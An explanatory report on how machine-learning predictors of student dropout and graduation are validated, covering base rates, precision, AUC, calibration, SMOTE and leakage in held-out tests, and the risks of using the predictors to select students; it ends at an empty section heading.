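# Validating machine-learning predictors of student success in higher education: held-out accuracy, base rates and the risks of using them for selection

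## What do student-success predictors predict, and who uses them?

A student-success predictor is a model that uses what a university knows about a student or applicant to estimate the chance of a stated outcome, such as dropping out or graduating within six years. Universities, or the companies they hire, build these models from the records of past students whose outcomes are known, then apply them to current students and applicants. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) lists admissions, budgeting and extra help for students among the decisions that the predictions inform. In the United States, demand for the models comes largely from the number of students who never finish. Of those who entered college in autumn 2019, 61.1% had earned a degree or other credential six years later (Spitalniak, 2025, *College completion rate holds steady above 61%*).

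### From records to a flag

By the end of a student's first term, a university may hold her school grades, credits earned, term grades, financial aid records and a log of her clicks on the course website. Early prediction projects relied mainly on academic records and website data, according to *Predictive Analysis of Student Data* (2017), a study by NASPA, the American association of student affairs staff. *The Power of Prediction*, published by Insight Into Academia, describes newer systems that also use gradebooks, financial records and advisers' notes. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025) adds student ID card swipes to the list.

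One of the simplest predictors, a logistic regression, gives each record a weight, adds up the weighted records and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the outcome is "does not return for a second year". With made-up weights, Ruth's sum looks like this:

| Record | Ruth's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +3.20 |
| School grade average (out of 4) | 3.0 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
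| First-term grade average (out of 4) | 2.4 | −0.80 | −1.92 |
| Credits earned in the first term | 9 | −0.12 | −1.08 |
| Receives need-based aid (1 = yes) | 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Days a week active on the course website | 5 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.70** |

The conversion is risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). A total of −0.70 gives 1 / (1 + 2.01), or about 33%. Fitting software chooses the weights by searching for the values that make the known outcomes of past students as probable as possible. The weights reflect only correlations, so the last line of the sum is no reason to think that an extra day on the website would keep Ruth enrolled.

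Machine-learning models such as random forests and neural networks replace a regression's single list of weights with many branching rules or stacked layers of calculation. Any improvement in prediction comes from patterns that hold for some students and not for others. *Under a Watchful Eye* (Barshay and Aslanian, 2019) describes one such pattern at Georgia State University in Atlanta. Aspiring nurses with a B-minus in introductory English often did badly in biology, chemistry and anatomy and dropped out, while accounting majors graduated even with a C in the same course. A regression can capture this pattern too, but only if the analyst adds it to the model.

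A university needs a threshold to act on a risk score such as Ruth's 33%. Suppose hers phones every student whose risk is above 30%, because its advisers don't have time for more calls. The predictor then flags Ruth. If she had passed one more three-credit course with the same grade average, her total would be −1.06 and her risk 26%, and no adviser would call. Georgia State rates students green, yellow or red, which requires two thresholds. Keenan Robinson, a real student whom Barshay and Aslanian followed, finished his first year there with a B average and a yellow rating.

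### What counts as success

Student-success predictors define success in different ways, which helps explain why Robinson, a B student, got a yellow light. He wanted to study nursing, and his adviser told him that he would need a grade average of at least 3.5 to get into the programme. He was a little short of it. For him, success in effect meant reaching that average. Other predictors estimate whether a student will pass a particular course, return for a second year or graduate within a set time, and a student can easily succeed by one of these definitions and fail by another.

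The choice of definition changes the base rate, which is the share of a population in which the outcome, here failure, occurs. In *Should Colleges Invest in Machine Learning?*, Yanagiura (2020) followed 47,956 people who entered community colleges (two-year public colleges) in two US states in 2011. Their failure rate was 32.7% if failure meant not returning for a second term, and 77.6% if it meant not completing a credential within six years.

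The length of the window also matters at universities with better completion rates. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Graduation Rates* reports 4,222 entrants in the 2019 cohort, of whom 2,293 graduated within four years, 532 in their fifth year and 90 in their sixth. The base rate for "did not graduate on time" would be 46% with a four-year limit and 31% with a six-year one. A longer window also means older training data, because a six-year model can be trained only on students who entered at least six years ago.

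Studies also differ in which credentials they count as success. Education Next's *Big Data on Campus* describes a study of Virginia's community colleges that counted any college-level credential earned within six years as graduation, whether the student earned it there or at a four-year school. By that standard, 34% of the students graduated. Gándara and colleagues studied people who had attended four-year institutions and counted only a bachelor's degree or higher, earned within eight years of expected high-school graduation. A student who left with a two-year associate degree would count as a success only in the first study. Yanagiura points out that some community college students enrol only to take a few courses for a particular skill. In a model of credential completion, these students count as failures even though they may have learned what they came to learn.

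Even with a fixed definition of success, completion rates differ between groups of students. Among US students who started in 2019, 67.1% of those who began full-time had completed by the sixth year, against 34.1% of those who began part-time, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Yearly Progress and Completion*. Predicting success at a university with many part-time students is therefore a different problem from predicting it at a residential campus.

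### Counting the errors

Once the outcomes are known, every student falls into one of four cells. Suppose Ruth's university applied its predictor to 200 first-year students, and 50 of them did not come back. The base rate was therefore 25%.

| | Did not return | Returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 30 (false alarms) | 60 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (missed failures) | 120 | 140 |
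| **Total** | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A false alarm is a student whom the predictor flags but who succeeds, or would have succeeded. A missed failure is a student who fails without a flag. Three rates follow from the table:

- **Recall** is the share of the failing students whom the predictor flags: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged students who do fail: 30 of 60, or 50%.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of the succeeding students whom the predictor flags: 30 of 150, or 20%.

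Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 30 false alarms. An adviser calling the flagged students cares about precision, which here means that half of her calls go to students who would have come back anyway. The false-alarm rate matters to students who are going to succeed, since one in five of them will be flagged by mistake.

These rates depend on the threshold as well as the model. If the university lowers the threshold from 30% to 20%, the predictor flags everyone it flagged before, plus some others. Recall and the false-alarm rate then either rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls because the added students have lower estimated risks. AUC and calibration instead evaluate the scores themselves. AUC measures how well the scores rank failing students above succeeding ones, and calibration is how closely the estimated risks match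 actual failure rates, for example whether about 33% of the students with Ruth's score fail.

The research papers use the opposite convention. Gándara and colleagues treat graduation as the "positive" result, so they use "false negative" for what this report calls a false alarm, a predicted failure for a student who graduates.

### How the practice spread

Admissions researchers were using regressions like these to predict first-year university grades from school grades and test scores long before machine learning became popular. A later approach uses the credits students earn early on as a sign of whether they will finish. Yanagiura traces this approach to 1999 work by the researcher Clifford Adelman.

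Companies began selling the predictions around 2011. Barshay and Aslanian report that Georgia State signed a contract that year with EAB, a spin-off from a hospital consultancy, before EAB had a prototype. EAB then analyzed ten years of data and 140,000 student records. Mark Milliron, who had been awarding grants at the Gates Foundation, left to found a competitor, Civitas Learning, while Gates and other foundations were paying colleges to buy data tools. By 2019 more than 30 companies were selling to a market worth some $500 million, and a college typically paid $300,000 a year. James Wiley, the analyst Barshay and Aslanian quote on prices, works for a firm that consults for companies in the industry, so the figures come from a source with ties to the sellers.

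The number of institutions that use predictors is harder to establish than the usual citations suggest. Barshay and Aslanian gave an estimate of 1,400 US colleges and universities in August 2019, and Education Next repeated it in 2021. This figure is consistent with Wiley's statement that a third of institutions had bought such systems, but both may well come from the same estimate.

The other popular figure, 89%, comes from *Institutions' Use of Data and Analytics for Student Success* (2018), a survey report from the Association for Institutional Research (AIR). The survey had 970 staff respondents, according to *Student Success Is Everyone's Responsibility* by EDUCAUSE, a university technology association that partnered on the survey. Of these staff, 89% reported investment in predictive "data and analytics studies", which could mean a single pilot. The figure is often misreported. Gándara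 and colleagues, for instance, attribute it to a survey of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities, but several respondents could have worked at the same one.

More recent surveys asked narrower questions and found lower rates of use. EDUCAUSE (2024) polled 103 people in higher education in autumn 2024. Predictive analytics was most common in decisions about enrolment, where 33% reported it. For student success and retention, 55% reported descriptive analytics, which only summarise what has happened. The most recent survey, *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), polled US technology chiefs in March and April 2026. Among those who answered, 54% said that their institution uses predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, and 55% said that it predicts enrolment and retention. Only 17% reported no use for student success at all.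 The rate of use in this survey is therefore about half or more than four in five, depending on which answer is cited.

About half is probably the better estimate for predictors that flag individual students, but it is uncertain. Flaherty and Custer received 130 responses to 2,379 invitations, and chiefs who had such systems may have been more likely to reply, which the stated margin of error of 8 percentage points doesn't account for. Having a system also doesn't mean an institution uses it well. In a survey of 271 student success administrators, Flaherty (2026), in *The Priority?*, found that many institutions still struggled to collect and use student data.

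### Support use and selection use

Ruth's university used her score to decide whether to phone her. This is support use, in which the prediction determines who is offered help. In selection use, the prediction influences who gets or loses a place.

When a university uses the predictions to offer support, the 30 false alarms in the table are students who receive an advising call they did not need. This does little harm, though perhaps some, since Education Next raises the concern that the label "at risk" could make students doubt that they belong. If the university used the predictions for selection, it would reject those 30 students, who would have returned for a second year. Ruth may well be one of them. If the scores are well calibrated, two out of three students with her 33% risk return, so a university that turned away everyone above its 30% line would reject many people who were more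 likely than not to succeed.

Missed failures also have different consequences in the two uses. In support use, 20 students drop out without anyone having called them, whereas in selection use those 20 are admitted and then drop out. Advocates of selection can fairly cite this harm. Barshay and Aslanian note that debt often leaves American students who drop out worse off than if they had never enrolled.

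A university can move from supporting students to selecting them without building much that is new. Machine Learning Times raised this possibility about the University of Texas at Austin, which used a predictive "Dashboard" to direct help to students. Public universities under pressure to improve their graduation rates could use the same kind of data to identify at-risk applicants and reject them. Consultants in the field agreed that this could happen but were not particularly worried, saying that the most selective colleges already sort applicants this way. An admissions model would have less data, though. When Ruth applied, only her school grades and perhaps her financial need were available, because the three records from her first term did not exist yet.

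Some cases fall between the two uses. Officials at Georgia State stress that the faculty, not the predictor, choose who enters the nursing programme. The system predicts their choice a year or two early, so that students who are unlikely to get in can switch fields before spending time on credits that count towards nothing else. Robinson moved to respiratory therapy before any faculty member had considered his application. He told Barshay and Aslanian that he liked it, but the field pays, on average, $11,000 a year less than nursing.

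## Why can a high accuracy figure say so little?

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that turn out right. The predictor at Ruth's university was right about 30 of the students it flagged and 120 of those it didn't, so its accuracy was 150 out of 200, or 75%. But 150 of the 200 students came back, so a rule that flags nobody would also have been right 75% of the time.

### The do-nothing baseline

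An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of predicting the more common outcome for every student, which requires knowing only the base rate. If p is the base rate of failure, predicting that every student will pass has an accuracy of 1 − p, and predicting that every student will fail has an accuracy of p. The baseline is the larger of the two. GRADE, a system that the University of Texas at Austin used on applicants to its computer science PhD, had an accuracy of 87.1%, only 2.7 percentage points above the baseline of 84.4%.

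The baseline depends on how a study defines failure. For Yanagiura's community college students, it is 67.3% if failure means not returning for a second term and 77.6% if it means not completing a credential. A model with 80% accuracy would beat the baseline by 12.7 points in the first case but by only 2.4 points in the second.

When fewer than half of students fail, a predictor is more accurate than the baseline of flagging nobody only if more than half of its flags are correct. Each correct flag adds one right prediction to the baseline's total, and each false alarm removes one. The predictor at Ruth's university made 30 correct flags and 30 false alarms, so it was no more accurate than the baseline.

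Meehl and Rosen (1955) brought this argument into psychological testing in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They were writing about clinics, where psychologists used test scores to help diagnose patients and choose their treatment. They argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. This was difficult or impossible to check for the great majority of published tests, because reports almost never gave the base rates.

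### From recall to precision

The base rate also determines how far an adviser can trust a flag. Correct flags make up recall × p of all students, and false alarms make up false-alarm rate × (1 − p). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

Bayes' rule converts the chance that a failing student is flagged into the chance that a flagged student fails. Suppose two universities with 10,000 students each use the same predictor, which has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. At one university 10% of students fail, and at the other 40% do.

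| | 10% fail | 40% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 800 | 3,200 |
| Missed failures | 200 | 800 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Succeed without a flag | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| **Precision** | **31%** | **73%** |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 90% | 60% |

The predictor correctly classifies 80% of the students who fail and 80% of those who succeed, so its accuracy is 80% at both universities, even though their failure rates differ. At the university where few students fail, that is ten percentage points lower than the accuracy of flagging nobody, and more than two-thirds of the flagged students succeed. At the other university, it is twenty points higher, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged students fail.

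The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of failure by recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 4. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. With this predictor, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above 20%. A university that buys a predictor based on results from a place with many more dropouts should expect lower precision, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. The same arithmetic applies to groups within one university that have different base rates.

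Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to treat recall as if it were precision. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later tested for the same mistake in judgments of personality. Someone making it about students would hear that a predictor "catches 80% of dropouts" and conclude that 80% of the students it flags will drop out. At the university with a 10% failure rate, 69% of the flagged students will not drop out.

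### When there are not enough places for everyone

Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, applied Meehl and Rosen's argument to the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. In their example, 60% of applicants would graduate if admitted, the university admits 30%, and the test has a correlation of only 0.15 with graduation. Of every 100 applicants, the university admits 20 who would graduate and 10 who would not, and rejects 40 who would graduate and 30 who would not. It therefore makes 50 right decisions, compared with 60 under what Schonemann and Heene call random admission. They conclude that the GRE often leads to more errors than chance would.

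However, the figure of 60 right decisions comes from admitting all 100 applicants, and this university has only 30 places. A lottery for those places would, on average, admit 18 people who would graduate and 12 who would not, making 46 right decisions. The test is slightly better than a lottery, with two more graduates for every 30 people admitted. The same problem affects Schonemann and Heene's broader claim that when more than 70% of applicants would graduate, even a test with a correlation of 0.5 does worse than random admission at almost any number of places.

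In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris defend their view that the objection from low base rates and many false alarms has merit in some situations but is generally inappropriate in personnel selection. Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel had disputed this in 1993. The lottery comparison gives one reason to side with Martin and Terris. An institution that must turn most people away will reject many who would have succeeded, whatever method it uses, so its predictor should be compared with another way of filling the same places. This defence doesn't extend to a university that removes enrolled students or rejects applicants it has room for. Such a university could keep or admit everyone, and a predictor that makes more errors than that policy is hard to justify.

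### What other measures show and hide

Most alternatives to accuracy also need a baseline. The table gives the scores a predictor can get from the base rate alone, without information about individual students.

| Measure | 10% fail | 40% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1, flagging everyone | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.10 | 0.40 |
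| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.24 |

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of succeeding students who get no flag. The predictor in the worked example scores 80% at both universities, compared with 50% for any rule that treats all students alike. Yet 31% of its flags are right at one university and 73% at the other. Balanced accuracy also builds in a judgment about how much each kind of error matters. At a 10% failure rate, one missed failure lowers it as much as nine false alarms do, because there are nine times as many succeeding students as failing ones.

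**F1** combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value of either pulls it down. The example predictor has an F1 of 0.44 at the university where 10% fail and 0.76 where 40% fail. F1 does not count the students who succeed without being flagged, so it changes with the choice of which outcome to detect. If the researchers at the first university treated success as the outcome to detect, the same predictions would have an F1 of 0.88, and predicting that everyone succeeds would score 0.95. Many papers treat graduation as the "positive" result, so a high F1 can be as uninformative as a high accuracy.

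**AUC** is the area under the ROC curve, a graph that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. Recall is calculated only from students who fail and the false-alarm rate only from those who succeed, so the proportion who fail doesn't affect AUC. This makes AUC convenient for comparing predictors across cohorts with different base rates, but a university can't tell from it how many flags will be wrong.

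A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Flagging students at random gives a precision equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.40 under this curve is no better than guessing at a university where the base rate is 40%, but four times what guessing would achieve where it is 10%.

All of these measures can be excellent even when the estimated risks are badly wrong. **A calibration plot** shows whether those estimates match the failure rates. The analyst sorts students into bands by estimated risk, then plots the average estimate in each band against the share who failed. If the predictor is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. But a model that gives every student the base rate is also perfectly calibrated, and it is no use for deciding whom to call.

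**The Brier score** reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared gap between the estimated risk and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and success as 0. Ruth's 33% adds 0.33², or 0.11, if she returns and 0.67², or 0.45, if she doesn't. If the base rate is p, assigning it to every student gives a score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 at the university where 10% fail and 0.24 where 40% do. A model that scores 0.09 is therefore worthless at the first and very good at the second. An analyst can't tell from the score alone whether poor ranking or poor calibration is responsible for a bad result.

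**Net benefit** is the only measure here that asks the university to state what its errors cost. For a student exactly at the 30% threshold of Ruth's university, calling and not calling should be equally good, so a 30% chance of a missed failure must matter as much as a 70% chance of a false alarm. The threshold therefore implies that a missed failure is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold t, the formula is

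net benefit = correct flags / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of students. For Ruth's university this is 30/200 − (30/200) × (3/7), or 0.086. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.071. The predictor that gained nothing in accuracy is therefore worth using for phone calls, provided that the calls help and the university really does think a missed failure is 2.3 times as bad.

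Accuracy is equivalent to net benefit when t is 50%, which treats both errors as equally bad. Suppose the university removed the flagged students after their first term, and considered removing a student who would have succeeded as bad as keeping one who would fail. The net benefit would then be exactly zero, the same as removing nobody, and it would be negative if wrongful removal were the worse error. Net benefit can therefore show that a predictor is worth using for support but not for selection, which AUC cannot show.

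### The dispute over AUC

*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) objects to AUC for this reason, in the context of risk assessment in criminal justice, child welfare and education. It describes how agencies commonly choose a model by its AUC and set the thresholds afterwards. The threshold determines how many people suffer each kind of error, so setting it is a policy choice, but the agency presents the whole model as technically validated.

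A model can rank people better than another model and still have lower accuracy. One paper gives an example with ten people, five of whom have the bad outcome. Model A has an AUC of 0.84 and model B only 0.64, but at a threshold of 0.5, A has an accuracy of 60% and B of 80%. This gap depends on the threshold, because A also reaches 80% if it flags seven people instead of five. Another pair in the same paper is a better example, because the model with an AUC of 0.88 can't exceed 80% accuracy at any threshold, while the one with 0.84 reaches 90%.

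Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also point out that AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every score leaves the order of the students, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. But at Ruth's university, it would cut her score from 33% to about 17%, and only students whose original score was above 60% would still exceed the 30% threshold, so advisers might no longer make most of their calls.

Baker, Bosch and colleagues replied in April 2024, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, that the problem is careless use of AUC rather than AUC itself. Accuracy and F1 don't measure calibration either, and any single measure will mislead anyone who relies on it alone. They object in particular to faulting AUC by the standard of accuracy, because accuracy depends strongly on the base rate. They also defend a US education report that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues had criticised for comparing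 models by AUC alone, since a more technical version of the report had considered nine measures.

Baker and colleagues disclose that they build such models themselves, two of them in large commercial education projects, which gives them some stake in the matter. They nevertheless agree that nobody should treat an AUC above 0.7 as "good enough" everywhere, and that a university with one fixed cut-off might more naturally measure performance at that cut-off. They argue for looking at a range of thresholds because next year's students will differ from this year's, and because a university may offer several kinds of help at different levels of risk. They suggest a partial AUC, which covers only the thresholds that a university might plausibly use.

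Some of their technical claims go too far. They write that AUC values can be safely compared between datasets, which is true if only the base rate differs. But AUC also depends on how much students' preparation varies, because students with similar grades are harder to rank. They also say that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval, but it does, because accuracy is a simple proportion. An accuracy of 80% on 10,000 independent test cases has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points.

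AUC estimates are less certain when one outcome is rare. By Hanley and McNeil's standard 1982 formula, an AUC of 0.75 measured on 500 students has a margin of error of about 0.04 if half of them fail and 0.08 if 10% do. A small study in which few students fail can't distinguish a mediocre predictor from a good one.

Baker and colleagues are right that accuracy is a poor measure, and AUC is a reasonable way to compare how well two models rank students. But the decision that affects students depends on a threshold, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue. The threshold determines whether Ruth gets a call, so a university that reports only an AUC leaves out the numbers she would need to judge the system.

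### Rebalanced data

When few students fail, a model may give hardly any student a risk above 50%, so recall will be very low if a researcher uses 50% as the threshold. A common response is to rebalance the training data so that both outcomes are equally common. The researcher can discard some records of students who succeeded (undersampling), duplicate some records of students who failed (oversampling) or create synthetic ones.

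SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial records of students with the rarer outcome. Tang, Jain and Colina (2024) describe the steps in *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Techniques for College Student Success Prediction*. The software takes a real student with the rarer outcome and finds the most similar students who had the same outcome. It picks one of them at random, then creates a record at a random point on the line between the two. If one dropout had 6 credits and a grade average of 2.0, and the other had 10 credits and 2.4, the artificial record might have 8 credits and 2.2.

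A model trained on rebalanced data overestimates the risk of failure, because failure is more common in the training data than among real students. At Ruth's university the base rate is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Rebalancing makes the odds 1 to 1, so it multiplies every student's estimated odds of failure by about 3. Ruth's estimated risk rises from 33% to 60%, although nothing about her has changed. If the university kept its threshold at 30%, the predictor would flag everyone with a real risk above 12.5%.

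In a logistic regression, this is roughly the same as adding 1.10 to every student's total. The ranking hardly changes, so the university could have found the same extra students, and kept usable risk estimates, by lowering the original model's threshold. An analyst can also reverse the distortion by dividing the predicted odds by 3, but this correction is only approximate after SMOTE, which changes the failing students' characteristics as well as their number. The safe course is to check calibration on real, unresampled students.

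Rebalancing the test data is a worse mistake. The predictor from the worked example has a precision of 31% at the university where 10% of students fail. On a test set with equal numbers of failing and succeeding students, its precision would be 80%, far higher than advisers at that university would see.

This seems to have happened in the study by Tang and colleagues. They compared ten models on 4,424 student records from a Portuguese polytechnic, covering 2,209 graduates, 1,421 dropouts and 794 students who were still enrolled. They used SMOTE to generate 2,203 synthetic records, which brought the two smaller groups up to 2,209 each. The accuracy of a random forest then rose from 78.1% to 84.0%, and they recommend the model partly on that basis.

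But 84.0% is the unweighted average of the model's accuracy in the three groups: 80% for dropouts, 83% for enrolled students and 89% for graduates. Overall accuracy equals that average when the test set has the same number of students in each group. With the real mix of students, it would be 85%. The test set used after SMOTE therefore appears to have included synthetic students. If so, the baseline fell from 49.9% to 33.3% between the two accuracy figures.

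Because the test set changed, the comparison can make SMOTE look either worse or better than it is. With SMOTE, the overall accuracy of logistic regression fell from 76.4% to 72.8%, but its average accuracy across the three groups rose from 66% to 73%. For the random forest, the share of enrolled students classified correctly rose from 36% to 83%. Some of that gain may not be real, since an invented student in the test set can lie between two real students from the training data, which is a form of leakage.

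### What studies of dropout report

Setiawan, Noersasongko and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Multi-class Prediction of Student Drop-out and Graduation*, reviewed 70 studies published in open-access journals between 2017 and 2025. They conclude that accuracy alone is an inadequate summary when one outcome is much more common than the other. The studies supplement it with many other measures, including precision, recall, F1, balanced accuracy and both kinds of curve. The review gives no count of the studies using each measure, so it can't be used to tell how many rely on accuracy alone.

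An overall figure can hide poor performance on some groups. One study in the review classified students as continuing, dropping out or changing course, and its F1 score was 99.6% for continuing students, 72.0% for dropouts and 44.4% for those who changed course. An average weighted by group size would mostly reflect the continuing students, who need the least attention.

Setiawan and colleagues counted how 70 studies handled imbalanced outcomes. Of these, 33 reported nothing on the subject, 16 used oversampling and 6 used undersampling. Only 2 adjusted the classification threshold, although this is the simplest remedy and does not change the estimated risks.

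Meehl and Rosen's complaint about missing base rates still applies 71 years later, even to this review. The review's table of representative results lists accuracies from 89% to 96% for predictors with two outcomes, but gives no base rates for them. Setiawan and colleagues recommend that future studies resample only the training data and report how common each outcome is in the full data and in every test portion, along with precision, recall and F1 for each outcome. Their checklist doesn't include any measure of calibration, so a study could follow all of it and still publish a poorly calibrated predictor, such as one that puts Ruth's risk at 60%.

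## How should a predictor be tested on students it has not seen?

All the measures in the previous section can look excellent if an analyst calculates them on the same students used to build the model. A flexible model such as a random forest can fit the quirks of individual students, for example that the one with a 2.4 average, nine credits and need-based aid came back. These quirks don't carry over to next year's entrants. A sound test therefore uses held-out data, meaning records that the analyst doesn't use at any step of building the model, including the choice of inputs and settings.

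There are several ways to hold records out, and they answer different questions.

| Design | What the analyst does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Sets aside, say, 30% of the records at random | Does the model work on other records from the same years? |
| k-fold cross-validation | Divides the records into k parts and tests on each in turn | The same, with every record tested once |
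| Nested cross-validation | Also chooses the model's settings inside each training part | The same, without a bonus for trying many settings |
| Grouped split | Keeps all of one student's records on the same side | Does it work on people who are new to it? |
| Later cohort | Trains on past entrants and tests on later ones | Would a model built then have worked afterwards? |
| Another institution | Tests on a different university's students | Does it work elsewhere? |
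| Silent trial | Scores current students, hides the scores and waits | Does it work on live data? |

The table lists the designs roughly from weakest to strongest. A random split with 10,000 students can be more informative than a silent trial with 60, and a university that builds a model for its own students may not care how it performs elsewhere.

### Splits within the same years

In five-fold cross-validation with 1,000 students, an analyst trains five models, each on 800 students, and tests each on the remaining 200. Every student gets one prediction from a model that was trained without their data. The average of the five results is more stable than the result of a single random split, but both methods mix entry years, so a model can be tested on some 2022 entrants after being trained on others. If the university made its first-year mathematics course harder in 2022, the training data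 would already reflect the change, which they would not in real use.

Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of model settings, such as the number of trees in a random forest, from inflating the accuracy estimate. Suppose an analyst compares 24 settings on the same 200 test students, and each has a true accuracy of 75%. Chance alone typically moves each result by about 3 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 24 would score about 81%. In practice, models with different settings misjudge many of the same students, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the best score still partly reflects luck. With nesting, the analyst chooses the settings using only the training part of each fold, then tests the chosen model on the part left out.

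*A Systematic Approach to Predicting Students' Academic Performance* (Yata Mones, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that k-fold cross-validation was the most common validation method. Simple train-test splits, typically 70:30 or 80:20, were also common, and nested validation was rarer. The review's account of validation methods mentions no test on a later cohort or at another institution. It still concludes that the results confirm the models' "generalizability", but these designs can show that only for students from the same years and institutions.

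The review is a weak guide to the whole field because Yata Mones could not obtain 473 of the 560 reports selected for full reading and excluded studies that dealt only with dropout. The review also cites a study of bushmeat consumption in Vietnam as evidence of high AUCs.

### How information leaks into a test

Leakage is information that reaches the model during training or testing but would not be available when the model is used. It can invalidate any of the designs above except a properly run silent trial.

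Using **inputs recorded after the prediction date** is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose Ruth's university wants predictions at the end of the first term but exports its old records in the summer. "Credits earned" then includes second-term credits for students who stayed, but only the credits earned before leaving for those who left. To prevent this, *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics* (Paz, 2025) proposes fixing an observation date for each prediction and building every input only from records up to that date.

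This rule is hard to follow. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a later paper by Paz, applied it to a civil engineering degree in Argentina, predicting dropout from data on the first three semesters. The first models had an AUC of 1.00. An audit found that two inputs, whether the student was still enrolled and whether she had graduated, came from after the cut-off. None of the students who were still enrolled had dropped out, compared with 89.3% of the others. The mistake was noticeable because the score was perfect, whereas a leak that raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85 would have looked like good modelling.

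**Tuning on the test set** includes the search through 24 settings and, less obviously, the choice of a threshold. If an analyst tries every threshold from 10% to 50% on the test students and reports the one with the best F1, the analyst has used those students' records to build the predictor. The threshold needs to be chosen using other records.

Rebalancing the data before splitting it can put copies of the same student in both the training and test sets. If an analyst triples every dropout's record and then assigns a random 30% of all records to the test set, each dropout record in the test set has a 91% chance of having at least one copy in the training set. A flexible model can then identify dropouts by their exact combination of grades and credits. Filling in missing grades with an average that includes the test students is a milder version of the same mistake.

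**Wrong labels for recent entrants** arise when a university counts every student without a degree on file as a failure. Nearly everyone who entered last year is then labelled a dropout, because they have not had time to graduate. A model trained on these records will treat a recent entry date as a strong sign of failure. The test won't reveal the error, because the test labels contain it too. An analyst can avoid it by using only cohorts whose time limit for graduating has passed, or by using a survival model, which records recent entrants as not having dropped out so far and assumes nothing about what they do next.

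The fifth kind of leakage, **one student on both sides of the split**, can occur even without duplicated records, because many students have several genuine ones.

### One person, two enrolments

The Open University Learning Analytics Dataset is a public collection of records from a British distance-learning university. It covers course runs in 2013 and 2014 and includes students' background data, assessments and clicks on the course website. Researchers use it heavily, partly because few universities publish anything similar. It contains 32,593 enrolments by 28,785 students, so some students appear more than once.

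If an analyst randomly assigns 30% of enrolments to the test set and the rest to the training set, a student with two enrolments has a 42% chance of having one in each. Assuming nobody enrolled more than twice, about 1,600 students would be in both sets, and their records would make up about 16% of the test set.

Da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, used these data to predict withdrawal week by week. They turned each enrolment into weekly rows and kept all of its rows on the same side of the split. This prevents a much worse leak, in which a model trains on a student's sixth week and is tested on her seventh. But they describe grouping only by enrolment, both in the split and in calibration, so a student with more than one enrolment could still be on both sides. Their second paper, *A Unified Survival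 Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), reports an audit that found no "identity leakage", but the audit checked only whether enrolments were shared between the two sides, so it could have missed students who were.

The effect on the first paper's results is probably small, because its main model is a logistic regression, which can't memorise individuals the way a forest can. The second paper is more of a concern, because a type of random forest did best among the models that used early-course data. How much this matters also depends on the intended use. The Open University could legitimately use a student's 2013 course to predict how she will do in 2014, but a random split also uses some students' 2014 courses to predict their 2013 results.

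The first paper calls its split "temporal", which could easily mislead readers. Da Silva and colleagues grouped enrolments by outcome and length in weeks, then drew 30% of each group at random. A record from 2014 can therefore help predict a withdrawal in 2013. The second paper states that all 22 course runs appear in both the training and test data, and that the results don't show how the models would perform on unseen courses.

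The first paper also held out five whole course runs. The AUC in those runs ranged from 0.765 to 0.839, compared with 0.840 in the main test, which used a random split.

Those AUCs measure how well the model ranks weekly rows, most of which belong to students in no immediate danger of leaving. The AUC for ranking enrolments is 0.77, and da Silva and colleagues recommend relying on it instead. Even this may be too high, because the score used for the ranking averages a student's weekly risks over the weeks she was observed, and observation ends when she withdraws. For a student who left in week 5, the score covers the weeks up to week 5, including any inactivity just before she left, so an adviser could not have calculated it on a fixed date.

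The second paper tested models that use only the first four weeks of activity. The best had a concordance of 0.674. Concordance is similar to AUC but also accounts for when students leave. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower one is closer to the accuracy an adviser could have had in week 4. It may still be somewhat too high, because the test appears to include students who withdrew during those four weeks and whose clicks stopped because they had already left.

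### Testing on later cohorts

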